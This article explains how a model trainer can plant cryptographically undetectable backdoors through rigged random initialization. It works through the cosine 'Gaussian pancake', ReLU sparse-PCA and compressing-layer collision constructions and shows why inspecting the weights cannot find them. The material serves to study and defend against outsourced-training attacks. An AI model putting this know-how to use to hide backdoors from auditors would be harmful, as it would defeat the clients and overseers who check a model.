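# Verifier-chosen random initialization as a defense against backdoors planted through randomness

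## Random numbers in training, and why a client might distrust them

Verifier-chosen random initialization is a safeguard for when one party orders a machine learning model and another, the trainer, produces it. Training a neural network begins with many random numbers. Normally the trainer generates them on its own machines, and nobody else checks how. Under the safeguard, a verifier who wants assurance about the finished model either picks the numbers or takes part in a procedure that prevents the trainer from picking them. The verifier may be a client who has paid for the model, an auditor or a regulator.

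The case for such a precaution comes from cryptography. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that a trainer who follows the agreed procedure on the agreed data, and cheats only in the random numbers, can still hide a backdoor in certain networks and use it to change the model's answers at will. Nobody with a realistic amount of computing power can find the backdoor by examining the finished network, if some mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

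### Weights, and why they start out random

A neural network is a long formula containing many adjustable numbers, called weights. Its units are arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives from the layer below by its weights, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a simple curve, the activation function. The worked example in *Detailed Derivation of The Backpropagation Algorithm* (2026) has 64 input numbers and layers of 32, 16 and 10 units, which comes to 2,720 weights, while large language models have billions.

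Training sets the network's weights. The trainer runs examples through the network, measures the error, calculates which way to adjust each weight to reduce it, and moves each weight a small step in that direction. This procedure, repeated many times, is called gradient descent. It needs starting values for the weights, which are called the network's initialization.

Starting every weight at the same value, such as zero, does not work. All the units in a layer would compute the same output and receive the same correction, so they would stay identical throughout training, and a layer of 32 units could do no more than a layer of one. Random values make the units different from the start. Small weights keep the sums where the activation function is steep, whereas on its flat parts the network would learn very slowly. The code in the worked example therefore draws each weight between −1 and 1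 and divides it by the number of units in the layer. Two recipes have become standard, named after their first authors, Glorot and He. For a layer with n inputs and m outputs, Glorot's draws weights with variance 2/(m + n) and He's with variance 2/n (Fernández-Hernández, Mestre and colleagues, 2025, *Sinusoidal Initialization, Time for a New Start*).

Trainers usually make units differ by setting their starting weights at random. Fernández-Hernández and colleagues instead fill the weight matrices with values of sine waves, using a different frequency for each unit, and report an average gain of 4.9% in final accuracy over random starts. A trainer who must follow a published formula like this cannot choose the starting weights. But random draws remain the default, and random-feature networks are built on them. In these networks, the trainer draws the first layer at random, leaves it unchanged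 and trains only what follows. The mathematical guarantees for such networks depend on the distribution of that random layer, which is where the strongest backdoors in the 2022 paper are hidden.

### Seeds, generators and the other random draws

Training continues to use random numbers after initialization. In stochastic gradient descent, as *Build Your Own Neural Network From Scratch* (2026) explains, the trainer picks a random training example, or a small random batch, for each step instead of using the whole data set. Many runs also use dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units at each step, and augmentation, which randomly alters the training examples, for instance by flipping or cropping an image. Training an image generator may also use random noise at every step. *The FID Lottery* (2026) describes a model whose training uses separate sources of randomness for initialization,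 data order and noise, and finds that each contributes noticeably to the differences between runs.

A program usually computes these numbers from a short string, called the seed, rather than collecting them all from a physical source. A toy version takes the seed 7 and repeatedly multiplies by 5, adds 3 and keeps the remainder after division by 16. This produces 6, 1, 8, 11, 10, 5 and so on. Dividing each by 8 and subtracting 1 gives the starting weights −0.25, −0.875, 0, 0.375, 0.25 and −0.375. Anyone who knows the rule and the seed gets the same weights, which lets a second party repeat a run and check it.

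The toy rule is useless for security because anyone who sees one output can compute all the later ones. A cryptographic pseudorandom generator expands a seed into a long sequence that no efficient test can distinguish from true randomness. The generator's design needs as much scrutiny as the seed. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of Dual EC DRBG, in which researchers discovered a backdoor.

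In practice, "the seed" of a training run may be several seeds. In the experiments of *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), the seed set the initial weights and the dropout but was never passed to the component that shuffles the data, so all the runs in a group went through the data in the same order. An agreement about a seed therefore has to state which random draws the seed controls.

Even honestly drawn random numbers change a model in ways that a client who measures only average accuracy would miss. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten training runs at each of five sizes of language model, varying only the seeds for the initial weights and the data batches. Accuracy was similar across runs, apart from two outliers, but the runs agreed only moderately on individual answers, at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Accuracy can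 vary far more on inputs unlike the training data. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) reports differences that exceed 90% in the extreme case, among models that do equally well on familiar inputs.

### The bank and its loan classifier

Few clients can afford the hardware, energy and expertise needed to train a large model. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) points out that a small number of institutions therefore train networks for everyone else. Goldwasser and colleagues illustrate the risk of outsourcing with a bank that hires an outside company, Snoogle, to train a classifier. The classifier approves or refuses loans based on a customer's name, age, income, address and requested amount. The bank holds back some of its data and tests the classifier on it. Because this check is easy to run, Snoogle can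 hardly lie about the classifier's accuracy.

The check covers typical applications, though. If Snoogle has built in a way to turn any refusal into an approval with a tiny change to the file, random spot checks will almost never find it, and the bank will still measure the accuracy it paid for. Snoogle could then sell a "profile-cleaning" service that tells applicants which details to alter, such as the last digits of the requested amount, so that the bank's classifier approves the loan.

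Goldwasser and colleagues turned this worry into a definition. Let Train be the honest training procedure, which takes data and produces a classifier h that answers +1 or −1, approve or refuse. A backdoor is a pair of algorithms, Backdoor and Activate. Backdoor is itself a training procedure, but it produces two things: a classifier h̃ and a secret, the backdoor key. Activate takes an input x and the key and produces an altered input x′ that satisfies two conditions:

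- x′ lies within a fixed small distance γ of x;
- h̃(x′) = −h̃(x), so the answer flips.

This must hold for every x in a specified set, which contains all inputs in the strongest constructions. In the cosine networks of the 2022 paper, the key is a vector, and Activate adds it to the input. A parallel definition covers models that give a score between −1 and 1. In that definition, the key holder also chooses whether the score should go to −1 or 1.

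Classifiers have weak spots even when nobody has planted a backdoor. An adversarial example is an input altered so that the model's output on it is wrong or unexpected, and anyone can look for one. The owner of a backdoor can use its key to produce such inputs on demand, and the alterations can be much smaller. For inputs with d coordinates, the general geometric argument for natural adversarial examples allows changes of about √d, while planted ones need only about d^ε for some small ε above zero. With 10,000 coordinates and ε = 0.1, ignoring constants, that is 100 compared with about 2.5. However, how much the key adds is open to dispute. Bogdanov and colleagues note that, for the 2022 construction with cosine features, an efficient attacker without the key can do better than the trainer who has it. The backdoor would then be well hidden, but its key would give the trainer less advantage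 than it seems to.

### What "undetectable" means

A backdoor that the bank could find would be of little use to Snoogle. To say precisely when it cannot, cryptographers imagine a distinguisher, an algorithm A that receives a model, honest or backdoored, and outputs 1 or 0. Its advantage is the difference

|Pr(A(h) = 1) − Pr(A(h̃) = 1)|.

Honest and backdoored models are computationally indistinguishable if this advantage is negligible for every A that runs in polynomial time. "Negligible" means that as the security parameter n (roughly, the size of the problem) grows, the advantage eventually falls below 1/n, 1/n², and 1 over any higher power of n. A backdoored model that meets this standard must be about as accurate as an honest one, since otherwise A could tell them apart by measuring accuracy.

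Whether A can detect a backdoor depends largely on its access to the model. In black-box undetectability, A can only submit inputs and read the outputs. Goldwasser and colleagues achieve this for any model by adding a check for a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. Someone who inspects the network's internals may well find the added check.

For white-box undetectability, A receives the complete description of the model, including every weight. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that two types of random-feature network have this much stronger property, assuming that particular mathematical problems are hard. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (Collins, Cumberland and colleagues, 2026) builds one of the two constructions with ordinary scientific Python libraries. Its statistical tests found no difference between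 clean and backdoored models, though the networks were small. Such tests cannot establish undetectability, which still rests on the hardness assumption.

Statistical undetectability must hold even against tests with unlimited computing power. It requires the total variation distance between the distributions of honest and backdoored models to be small. This distance is the largest advantage any test can have. If it is 0.02 and the client is equally likely to hold an honest or a backdoored model, the best possible test guesses right 51% of the time. Bogdanov and colleagues reach this standard, with all the weights in view, for deep networks whose first layer is random and compresses the input. Their backdoor makes distant inputs produce nearly the same output, instead of making close inputs produce different ones. The guarantee is weaker in one respect, because the distance shrinks toward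 zero too slowly as the networks grow to count as negligible, so an efficient test keeps a small edge.

All these definitions concern the model, not how it is used. Collins and colleagues observe that a key holder who adds the same vector to successive inputs might leave a recurring pattern in the client's logs, even though the model itself looks clean.

### From inspecting weights to certifying the run

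The most obvious way to learn what an AI system will do is to examine the finished system thoroughly, but this cannot reveal a backdoor that is white-box undetectable. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a training method guaranteed to produce classifiers with no adversarial examples. If that method admits an undetectable backdoor, there is another classifier in which every input has an adversarial example, and no efficient algorithm can tell it from the robust one. Examining the weights could then never certify robustness. The white-box proofs of 2022 apply to networks with a random, untrained first layer. Most networks in use change all their layers during training, and the proofs don't establish whether a backdoor planted in the starting weights would survive that.

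A client can also try to disable a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues analyze one method that adds random noise to each input and averages the model's answers. It protects against alterations much smaller than the noise, but the client has to know roughly how large the alterations are, and a trainer who knows the noise level can prepare a backdoor that uses larger ones. More noise also makes the model less accurate.

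The remaining option is to check how the model was made. *Backdoors in ML Models*, lecture notes by Vaikuntanathan, Choi and Wu (2026), lists what a dishonest trainer might tamper with: the training data, the random numbers, the training algorithm or the model itself. In the Institute for Advanced Study's *Finding vulnerabilities in machine learning* (2022), Or Zamir, a co-author of the 2022 paper, suggested that trainers might deliver "some proof that they didn't do anything suspicious" along with the network. Cryptographers have methods that let a party that has carried out a long computation convince another party, with much less computing power, that it did so correctly. A trainer could use them to prove that it ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data.

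A proof that the trainer ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data is not enough if it leaves the random numbers uncertified. In the white-box constructions, the trainer follows the algorithm and uses the agreed data but takes the random numbers from a rigged source, so a proof that accepts whatever numbers the trainer supplies will still pass. Publishing the numbers afterwards does not help. Any particular set of values could have come up in an honest draw, and no efficient test can distinguish the rigged numbers from fair ones, so an inspector who sees only the values has no practical way to determine how the trainer picked them.

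A proof of computation also has a more general limit, which Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues pointed out in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (2020). Such a proof can show that the trainer did what it promised, but not that the resulting model is good. A model trained on skewed data still passes, as does one that performs badly even though the trainer followed the prescribed procedure.

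The 2022 paper names three ways of certifying the randomness:

- The verifier supplies the random numbers, as part of the input to the training.
- The trainer generates the numbers and proves to the verifier that it sampled them correctly.
- Several servers, not all of them dishonest, generate the numbers together by a coin-flipping protocol, a procedure for producing random bits that no single participant controls.

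Seeds keep the verifier's task light, because a few dozen bytes and an agreed generator can stand in for billions of random numbers. But each of these remedies also requires a proof, and according to Goldwasser and colleagues, producing it takes considerably more work than the training alone. They consider it a more serious limitation that the scheme assumes the client can specify the training and needs only someone else's computers. If a bank also buys Snoogle's expertise and lets Snoogle decide how to train the classifier, it has no prescribed training run to check the actual one against. Goldwasser and colleagues left that harder case to future work.

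## Backdoors hidden in random cosine and ReLU features

Goldwasser and colleagues construct white-box undetectable backdoors in random-feature networks with a single hidden layer. One version uses the cosine as its activation function, and the other uses the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. In both, a dishonest trainer draws the hidden layer from a distribution that closely resembles the agreed one but contains a secret direction.

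### The cosine network

Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht introduced Random Fourier Features in 2007 as a fast approximation to methods that classify an input by its similarity to known examples. The input x is a list of d numbers. For each of m features, the trainer draws a vector g_i of d independent numbers from the standard normal distribution, and a phase b_i uniformly between 0 and 1. The feature is

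cos(2π(⟨g_i, x⟩ + b_i)),

where ⟨g_i, x⟩ is the inner product: multiply matching coordinates and add up the results. Training chooses only the output weights w_i. The finished classifier is

h(x) = sgn( Σ w_i cos(2π(⟨g_i, x⟩ + b_i)) ).

The sum is the score, and its sign is the answer, +1 or −1. The backdoor works with any standard method the trainer uses to fit the output weights, including methods designed to resist adversarial examples.

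Random cosines are useful because they preserve similarity. If two inputs differ by a vector δ, the correlation between their features is on average exp(−2π²‖δ‖²), which is 0.82 at a distance of 0.1 and 0.007 at 0.5. The classifier therefore treats nearby inputs alike and has almost no basis for comparing inputs half a unit apart.

### How the key flips every cosine

A cosine changes sign when its argument shifts by half a turn plus any whole number of turns. In the formula above, a full turn corresponds to 1, so adding a vector to the input flips the sign of feature i if the vector's inner product with g_i is a half-integer, such as 0.5 or −2.5. With enough honestly drawn features, no short vector flips all of them at once. A dishonest trainer can choose the vector first, as the backdoor key, and then draw the g_i so that this vector flips every feature.

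Cryptographers call the resulting distribution "Gaussian pancakes". Points from a normal distribution form a round cloud that thins out smoothly in every direction, whereas points from the pancake distribution lie on thin parallel sheets perpendicular to the key, where ⟨g, key⟩ is a half-integer. Sheets near the center hold more points than sheets further out, so the stack keeps the cloud's round outline. If the key has length 6.3, neighboring sheets are only 0.16 apart, while the cloud has a standard deviation of 1.

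Most coordinates of the key are zero. In the theorem, the key has d^(1/c) non-zero coordinates, for any constant c the trainer chooses, and its length is 2d^(1/2c). Where the key is zero, the coordinates of the g_i are ordinary normal samples.

To see the flip, write ⟨g_i, key⟩ = k + ½ + e_i, where k is a whole number and the error e_i is at most a small tolerance τ in size. For the altered input x + key, the feature becomes

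cos(2π(⟨g_i, x + key⟩ + b_i))
= cos(2π(⟨g_i, x⟩ + b_i) + 2πk + π + 2πe_i)
= −cos(2π(⟨g_i, x⟩ + b_i) + 2πe_i).

The first step splits the inner product into one part for x and one for the key. In the second, 2πk drops out because it is a whole number of turns, and the extra π reverses the sign of the cosine. For example, if ⟨g_i, x⟩ + b_i is 0.1, the feature is cos 36°, or about 0.81. If ⟨g_i, key⟩ is 3.5, adding the key changes the argument to 3.6 turns and the feature to about −0.81.

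Without errors, every term of the sum, and therefore the score, would change sign exactly, whatever weights training produced. With errors, each feature misses its target by at most 2πτ. Since the squares of the output weights add up to 1, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the error in the score to 2πτ√m. The answer is certain to flip only if the original score is further from zero than that.

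For this step, the proof needs a margin, so Goldwasser and colleagues assume that every valid input's score has magnitude at least 1 over some fixed power of m, and let the trainer choose τ small enough to stay within that margin. Collins and colleagues point out that the 2022 paper does not fully justify its choice of τ, because the right value depends on how fast m grows with d, but a small enough τ always exists. If the assumption holds only for some inputs, the guarantee covers only those. The others lie very close to the classifier's decision boundary, where the trainer could change their classification with standard techniques for finding adversarial examples.

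The finished network contains no code that checks for a trigger. An attacker activates the backdoor by adding one fixed secret vector to a file. Anyone who sees a single file before and after the change can subtract one version from the other to recover the vector, then use it on every other file.

### Why a backdoor detector would solve a lattice problem

An auditor with the full network can easily check a suspected key by computing its inner products with all the g_i and looking for a cluster at the half-integers. Finding the key is much harder. The auditor can try a vector v and average cos(2π⟨g_i, v⟩) over the features. The true key gives about −1, but a vector that differs from it by δ gives only about −exp(−2π²‖δ‖²). When ‖δ‖ is 0.5, the signal is 0.007, which is smaller than the variation of about 0.02 expected by chance with 1,200 features. The auditor therefore has to guess the key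 almost exactly, and the number of candidates grows exponentially with the number of non-zero coordinates in the key.

Guessing is only one method, and the proof has to exclude every efficient one. It does so through a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors, or CLWE. The solver receives many pairs (y, z), where y is a vector of n standard normal numbers and z lies between 0 and 1. In one version of the problem, z is uniformly random and has nothing to do with y. In the other,

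z = γ⟨y, s⟩ + e (mod 1),

where s is a hidden vector of length 1, γ is a fixed scale, e is a small normal error, and "mod 1" means keeping only the fractional part. The task is to tell which version the pairs come from. Joan Bruna, Oded Regev and two co-authors proved in 2021 that if γ is at least 2√n and the errors are not too small, an efficient solver would yield an efficient quantum algorithm for famous problems about lattices.

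CLWE samples can be turned into pancakes by keeping only the pairs in which z is close to ½ and then discarding z. If the pairs had the hidden structure, the inner product of each remaining y with γs is close to a half-integer, so these vectors are pancakes with the key γs. If z was unrelated to y, the remaining vectors are still normal. Anyone who can tell pancakes from normal vectors can therefore solve CLWE. To hide a key with n non-zero coordinates among d inputs, the trainer places the n coordinates of each pancake vector at random positions and fills the rest with normal numbers.

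The last step shows that a program that distinguishes backdoored cosine networks from honest ones can also distinguish pancakes from normal vectors. Someone with m vectors of unknown origin can use them as g_1 to g_m, draw the phases, train the output weights in the agreed way and run the program on the finished network. This network has exactly the distribution of an honest one if the vectors were normal and of a backdoored one if they were pancakes, so the program's answer shows which they were. This holds even if the program is also given the training data, since both networks come from the same data and the same procedure.

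A lattice is the grid of points formed by adding whole-number multiples of some basis vectors. Under the theorem, the backdoor is undetectable if at least one of two lattice problems is too hard for quantum computers. The first is estimating the length of a lattice's shortest non-zero vector, and the second is finding a full set of short independent vectors, each to within a factor polynomial in the dimension. This guarantee is unusually strong because it relies only on worst-case hardness. A detector that worked on randomly generated networks would lead to an algorithm that solves these problems for every lattice, including the hardest ones.

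Someone with unlimited computation could still find the key by exhaustive search, because a polynomial number of features contains enough information to determine it.

### What statistical tests on the weights can find

Collins and colleagues tested the construction on a network with 64 inputs and 1,200 features, using 6,000 training examples and a key with 10 non-zero coordinates. The backdoored network had an accuracy of 0.688, compared with 0.684 for a clean one. Adding the key flipped 86.9% of its answers. The rest did not flip because the tolerance τ was too loose. The error in the score depends on τ√m, which is about 3.5 at τ = 1/10. Reducing τ to 1/1,000 lowered τ√m to 0.035 and raised the flip rate to 99.8%.

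A strict tolerance makes the features harder to draw. The obvious method generates normally distributed vectors and discards those that do not fit the key. It keeps about 20% of them at τ = 1/10, but with longer keys and strict tolerances it would need tens of millions of attempts to fill one network. Collins and colleagues derived a formula that avoids discarding vectors by first picking a sheet and then a point close to it. Van Harskamp (2025), in *Implementing undetectable backdoor attacks in AI models*, also found a shortcut, drawing a normally distributed vector and sliding it along the key's direction to a sheet.

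Six statistical tests then compared the backdoored network with a clean one. Three examined the first-layer weights:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov comparison with the normal distribution | p = 0.394 |
| Shapiro–Wilk test of normality | p = 0.178 |
| Unusually large eigenvalues (Marchenko–Pastur) | none |

The other three tests compared the networks' behavior: the distribution of scores, the share of positive answers and the shape of the confidence margins. The lowest p-value among these was 0.081. At the usual 5% level, no test rejected the hypothesis that the networks were alike, including with the stricter tolerance and in a sweep over ten combinations of network and key size.

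These passes are weaker evidence than they look. Collins and colleagues ran the same tests on two clean networks as a control, and again nothing stood out. This shows that the tests raise few false alarms, but not that they could catch a real difference. The tests on the weights could not have caught one. Along the key's direction, the pancake distribution is the normal bell curve multiplied by a very fast oscillation, which averages out in any coarse measurement. For a key of length 6.3, the variance in that direction differs from the normal value by less than one part in 10^300. Eigenvalues depend on such variances, so an eigenvalue test cannot detect this difference, and single weights follow the bell curve just as closely.

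Collins and colleagues warn that the dimensions they used are not evidence of cryptographic security. They chose them for convenience, with at most 128 inputs and 40 non-zero key coordinates, whereas the hardness proofs are only asymptotic. They also expected a key with more non-zero coordinates to be easier to detect. In the 2022 proof, more non-zero coordinates make the key harder to detect, because their number is the dimension n of the CLWE problem.

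The trainer therefore has to make the alteration larger to hide it better. With 10,000 inputs and an exponent of 0.1, the key has two or three non-zero coordinates, few enough for an auditor to find by trying candidates. A key with 500 non-zero coordinates would be closer to the dimensions used in lattice cryptography, but its length would be 2√500, or about 45.

If the key is large enough for CLWE to be hard, testing the starting weights for normality cannot replace choosing them. Passing the test rules out a careless trainer who used the wrong distribution or planted a cruder pattern. More sophisticated tests would not help either, since the theorem covers every efficient test. A verifier who draws the g_i does not need to detect anything, because the trainer can no longer fit them to a key. The trainer could not feasibly find a fit by trying seeds, because the probability that 1,200 fairly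 drawn features all fit a given key at τ = 1/10 is about 10^−839.

### How much the key adds to a fragile network

An honest draw removes the key, but the cosine network remains easy to fool. In an experiment by Collins and colleagues, a random fake key flipped 48.9% of the answers. They treat this as the chance level, and it does show that the real key differs from a random vector. But it also means that someone with no secret could change almost half the answers by adding one random vector.

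van Harskamp got a similar result on a simpler task, deciding whether points lie inside a circle. The backdoored network was right 99.31% of the time on ordinary inputs and 6.62% of the time once the key was added. With random noise in place of the key it was right 50.19% of the time, which is no better than tossing a coin.

The similarity formula explains both results. Collins and colleagues' key has length 2√10, or about 6.3. After a shift of that length, the correlation between old and new features is about 10^−343, so the network's new answer is effectively a fresh random draw. A much shorter shift would also work, since a shift of half a unit already reduces the correlation to 0.007.

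Training the output weights differently cannot fix this. Averaging a feature over random shifts δ in all directions shrinks it to roughly exp(−2π²‖δ‖²) times its original value. The score is a weighted sum of features, so it shrinks by the same factor whatever the weights are. If the scores around an input average almost zero and are not all tiny, some must be positive and others negative. An attacker who can query the classifier only has to try random shifts of length 1/2, less than a twelfth the length of the key, until the answer changes. If each try works with probability 1/2, five tries all fail with probability 1/32.

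Bogdanov and colleagues measure the strength of a backdoor by comparing what the key holder can achieve with the best an efficient attacker can do without the key. A strength above 1 means the key gives its holder an advantage. Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn pointed out to them that the cosine backdoor has a strength below 1.

Goldwasser and colleagues had claimed the opposite because they compared the key with the √d from the general geometric argument. But that argument gives an upper limit on robustness for all classifiers, and a particular classifier may be much more fragile. In the cosine network, natural adversarial examples lie about half a unit away, however many inputs the network has. Goldwasser and colleagues also cite evidence that networks with random hidden layers resist adversarial attacks. That may be true of other networks, but not of cosine features drawn at this scale.

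The key is still useful in practice. It works on the first attempt, without any queries, and the same vector works for every input. A loan applicant who cannot experiment with the bank's classifier would gain more from Snoogle's key than from a random change. However, the bank may detect such a large shift. The network can learn only if similar files lie within a few tenths of a unit of each other, and a key of length 6.3 moves a file far outside that range. A bank that rejected implausible files would probably stop the attack.

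### The ReLU version

The second construction shows that the method does not depend on the cosine's periodicity. Its features are ReLU(⟨g_i, x⟩), again with Gaussian vectors g_i. The network averages them and outputs +1 if the average exceeds a threshold, which is the only parameter set by training.

The dishonest trainer picks a secret vector s of length 1 with k non-zero coordinates, and draws the g_i from a normal distribution whose variance is 1 + θ along s and 1 in every perpendicular direction. Searching for a direction like s is called sparse principal component analysis, or sparse PCA. Ordinary PCA looks for the directions in which data vary most, and sparse PCA restricts that search to directions that involve only a few coordinates.

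To activate the backdoor, the key holder replaces x with x + λs for some λ larger than 1/θ. The input to each ReLU becomes

⟨g_i, x⟩ + λ⟨g_i, s⟩.

If x has length 1 and is roughly at right angles to s, the variance of this number rises from 1 to 1 + λ²(1 + θ). The average of a ReLU over normally distributed inputs with standard deviation σ is σ/√(2π). With θ = 1 and λ = 2, the network's average rises from 0.40 to 1.20, which is above any threshold suitable for ordinary inputs. This backdoor can turn −1 into +1 but not the reverse. Goldwasser and colleagues only sketch the proof.

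The ReLU backdoor's undetectability depends on the hardness of the planted clique problem. In a random graph, each pair of N nodes is connected with probability ½. Someone may also have chosen a group of nodes and connected all of them to each other, forming a clique. The task is to tell whether this has happened. No known polynomial-time method can do so for groups much smaller than √N. Earlier work showed that an efficient test for sparse PCA, with suitable parameters, would provide such a method. A backdoor detector would give such a test, by the same argument as for cosine networks.

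The backdoor is hidden only for suitable parameters. The 2022 appendix allows θ to stay constant while the key has far fewer than √d non-zero coordinates, and a simple test can then find the key. With 10,000 input coordinates, 10,000 features, θ = 1 and a key with 10 equal non-zero coordinates, the weights on each of those 10 coordinates have a variance of 1.1. Honest weights have a variance of 1, and the typical error in measuring it from 10,000 weights is 0.014. An auditor who computes the variance of each coordinate would therefore find the key's coordinates about seven standard errors too high. If the key has 100 non-zero coordinates, the excess variance is only 0.01, which is smaller than the typical measurement error. A trainer who wants a sparser key has to weaken the spike to keep it hidden, which requires a larger change to the input.

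The key adds little here too. In an honest network of this type, the average is close to ‖x‖/√(2π), so the classifier mostly measures the input's length. Tripling an input of length 1 is also a shift of length 2 and also raises the average to 1.20, but it requires no secret. The key's main advantage is that it changes fewer coordinates. Van Harskamp also judged the model borderline unusable, after measuring an accuracy on the circle task of 54.62% for the honest version and 52.83% for the backdoored one.

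### What the undetectability rests on today

The cosine construction relies on the hardness of lattice problems. The original CLWE proof established that link with a quantum reduction, but there is now a classical route. Brakerski, Langlois and colleagues, in *Classical hardness of learning with errors*, proved classically that ordinary Learning With Errors, the discrete problem behind much modern cryptography, is at least as hard as standard worst-case lattice problems. Collins and colleagues describe a later direct reduction from that problem to CLWE. Together, these results mean that an efficient CLWE solver could be used to attack lattice problems without a quantum computer. van Harskamp describes the distinguishing problem as believed to be NP-hard, but this is an overstatement because the known NP-hardness proofs concern much closer approximations of the shortest vector than the CLWE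 reduction uses.

In November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that solves some problems on structured lattices far faster than cryptographers had thought possible. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) explains that structured lattices have special algebraic properties that generic lattices lack, and that these properties make cryptosystems more efficient. The algorithm exploits one such structure when the degree of the underlying ring, a size parameter, becomes extremely large.

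CLWE rests on arbitrary lattices, which the algorithm does not make easier to attack. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, Anthropic found no better attack, quantum or classical, on mainstream unstructured systems. Other results in the same collection strengthen the theory behind those systems. CIRG also mentions a separate classical attack, also on structured lattices, that uses OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long certain logic problems must take. This month's results therefore leave the assumption behind the cosine backdoor intact, and perhaps slightly stronger.

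The lattice results have no bearing on planted clique, which is a separate conjecture. Its foundations are weaker because it concerns random graphs, and its hardness is not based on that of any worst-case problem. Its difficulty is also limited, since checking every group of slightly more than 2 log₂ N nodes reveals a planted clique in time N^(O(log N)), which is more than polynomial but far less than exponential.

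Both backdoors leave evidence in the first layer. If someone finds an algorithm that breaks either assumption, an auditor who has kept the weights can use it to recover the key and check it against the features. A match in a cosine network would be close to proof, since honestly sampled weights practically never fit a short key. By then, however, the bank may have relied on the classifier for years. Storing the weights would not allow the same later detection of the backdoor that Bogdanov and colleagues hide in compressing layers, because honestly sampled and rigged weights have nearly the same distribution there.

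## Backdoors in a random compressing layer

The keys for cosine and ReLU networks change the network's answer. Bogdanov and colleagues instead plant a key that, when added to an input, changes every number in it but leaves the output almost the same. They hide the key in a random first layer that has fewer outputs than inputs. Drawing the random numbers fairly protects the client better here than in the cosine network, because nobody knows how to produce comparable inputs without a planted key.

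### Distant inputs with nearly equal outputs

*Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) describes networks that ignore changes that matter, the reverse of the oversensitivity to small changes that most research on adversarial examples addresses. Inputs that exploit this failure are called invariance-based adversarial examples. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) turned a handwritten 3 into a 5 by altering 20 pixels, and classifiers hardened against small alterations still classified it as a 3. One of the models they attacked was proven to keep 87% accuracy under alterations of a given size. On handmade examples with alterations of that size, its labels matched those of human judges only 12% of the time.

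Bogdanov and colleagues use a criterion that needs no human judge. Two different inputs x and x′ collide to within δ in a model M if

‖M(x′) − M(x)‖ ≤ δ.

A person might see x and x′ as the same thing. If they are photographs that differ by one brightness level per pixel, a good classifier should treat them alike. A collision does harm only if a system has to tell them apart.

Suppose the bank uses the network to compute a fingerprint of each file, and treats two files with nearly equal fingerprints as the same document. Someone with the key to this backdoor could then alter every number in a file without the bank's system detecting the change. However, Snoogle could not use the backdoor to turn a refused loan application into an approved one.

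### Three constraints on the network

The construction covers models of the form M(x) = g(Ax), where A is the first layer and g stands for all the later ones. They must satisfy three conditions:

- A is a table of m × n independent standard normal numbers, with m smaller than n, and training leaves it unchanged.
- The later layers neither stretch nor shrink distances much: α‖u − v‖ ≤ ‖g(u) − g(v)‖ ≤ β‖u − v‖ for fixed positive α and β.
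- The inputs are integers from a bounded range.

Engineers use random compressing matrices because of the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma (1984). It implies that ‖Ax‖ is close to √m‖x‖ for every x in a moderately large set, provided nobody chose the set by looking at A. The matrix therefore shortens the data while roughly preserving distances.

The condition on g is the most restrictive. The proof needs it so that any collision in the whole network is also a collision in A. An ordinary ReLU violates it by erasing the differences between negative numbers, so Bogdanov and colleagues use the "leaky" version, which multiplies negative numbers by a small constant such as 0.01. The later layers cannot compress either, since a matrix with fewer outputs than inputs sends some directions to zero. This excludes most classifiers, which end in a few outputs. Depth is less of an obstacle, since Vafa (2026)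 lists no hard limit on it in *Backdoors in ML*.

If inputs did not have to be bounded integers, anyone could produce collisions. The equation Av = 0 has fewer equations (m) than unknowns (n), so it has non-zero solutions, and adding one to an input doesn't change the output. Bogdanov, Rosen and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Robustness of Hypergrid Johnson-Lindenstrauss*, explain why requiring integers alone would not prevent this. An attacker could multiply v by a huge number and round the result, and the rounding errors would hardly matter. If the integers must also be bounded, the attacker can't scale v up that far, and the rounding errors are large enough to spoil the solution.

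### How the trainer plants the vector

Take a single row of weights, (0.81, −1.27, 0.45). Adding the vector (1, 1, 1) to any input changes this row's output by 0.81 − 1.27 + 0.45 = −0.01. Adding (1, −1, 1) changes it by 2.53. The trainer wants one vector z of plus and minus ones that nearly cancels in every row at once, and gets it by choosing z before the rows:

1. Choose each of the n entries of z by a fair coin flip, +1 or −1.
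2. For each row, draw a target b_i from a normal distribution with variance n, restricted to values between −κ√n and κ√n, where κ is a small number.
3. Draw an ordinary normal vector r_i and slide it along z until its inner product with z equals the target: a_i = r_i + ((b_i − ⟨r_i, z⟩)/n) z.

The slide typically moves each weight by about 1/√n. With 784 inputs that is 0.036, while the weights have a standard deviation of 1.

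To activate the backdoor, the key holder replaces x with x + z. Because the first layer is linear, A(x + z) = Ax + Az, and no entry of Az is larger than κ√n in magnitude. For a sign vector chosen independently of A, the entries would be around √n. The first layer's outputs for x and x + z are therefore nearly equal, and because the later layers stretch distances by at most β, the final outputs are too.

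### Why the rigged matrix looks honest

The sampler does not produce exactly the honest distribution. Let N(A) be the number of sign vectors that satisfy the bound for a matrix A. The trainer could have started from any of these vectors as z, so matrices with more of them come up more often. The density of the rigged matrices is the honest density times N(A), divided by the average of N. If the average is 100, a matrix with 110 such vectors appears 1.1 times as often as it would under the honest distribution.

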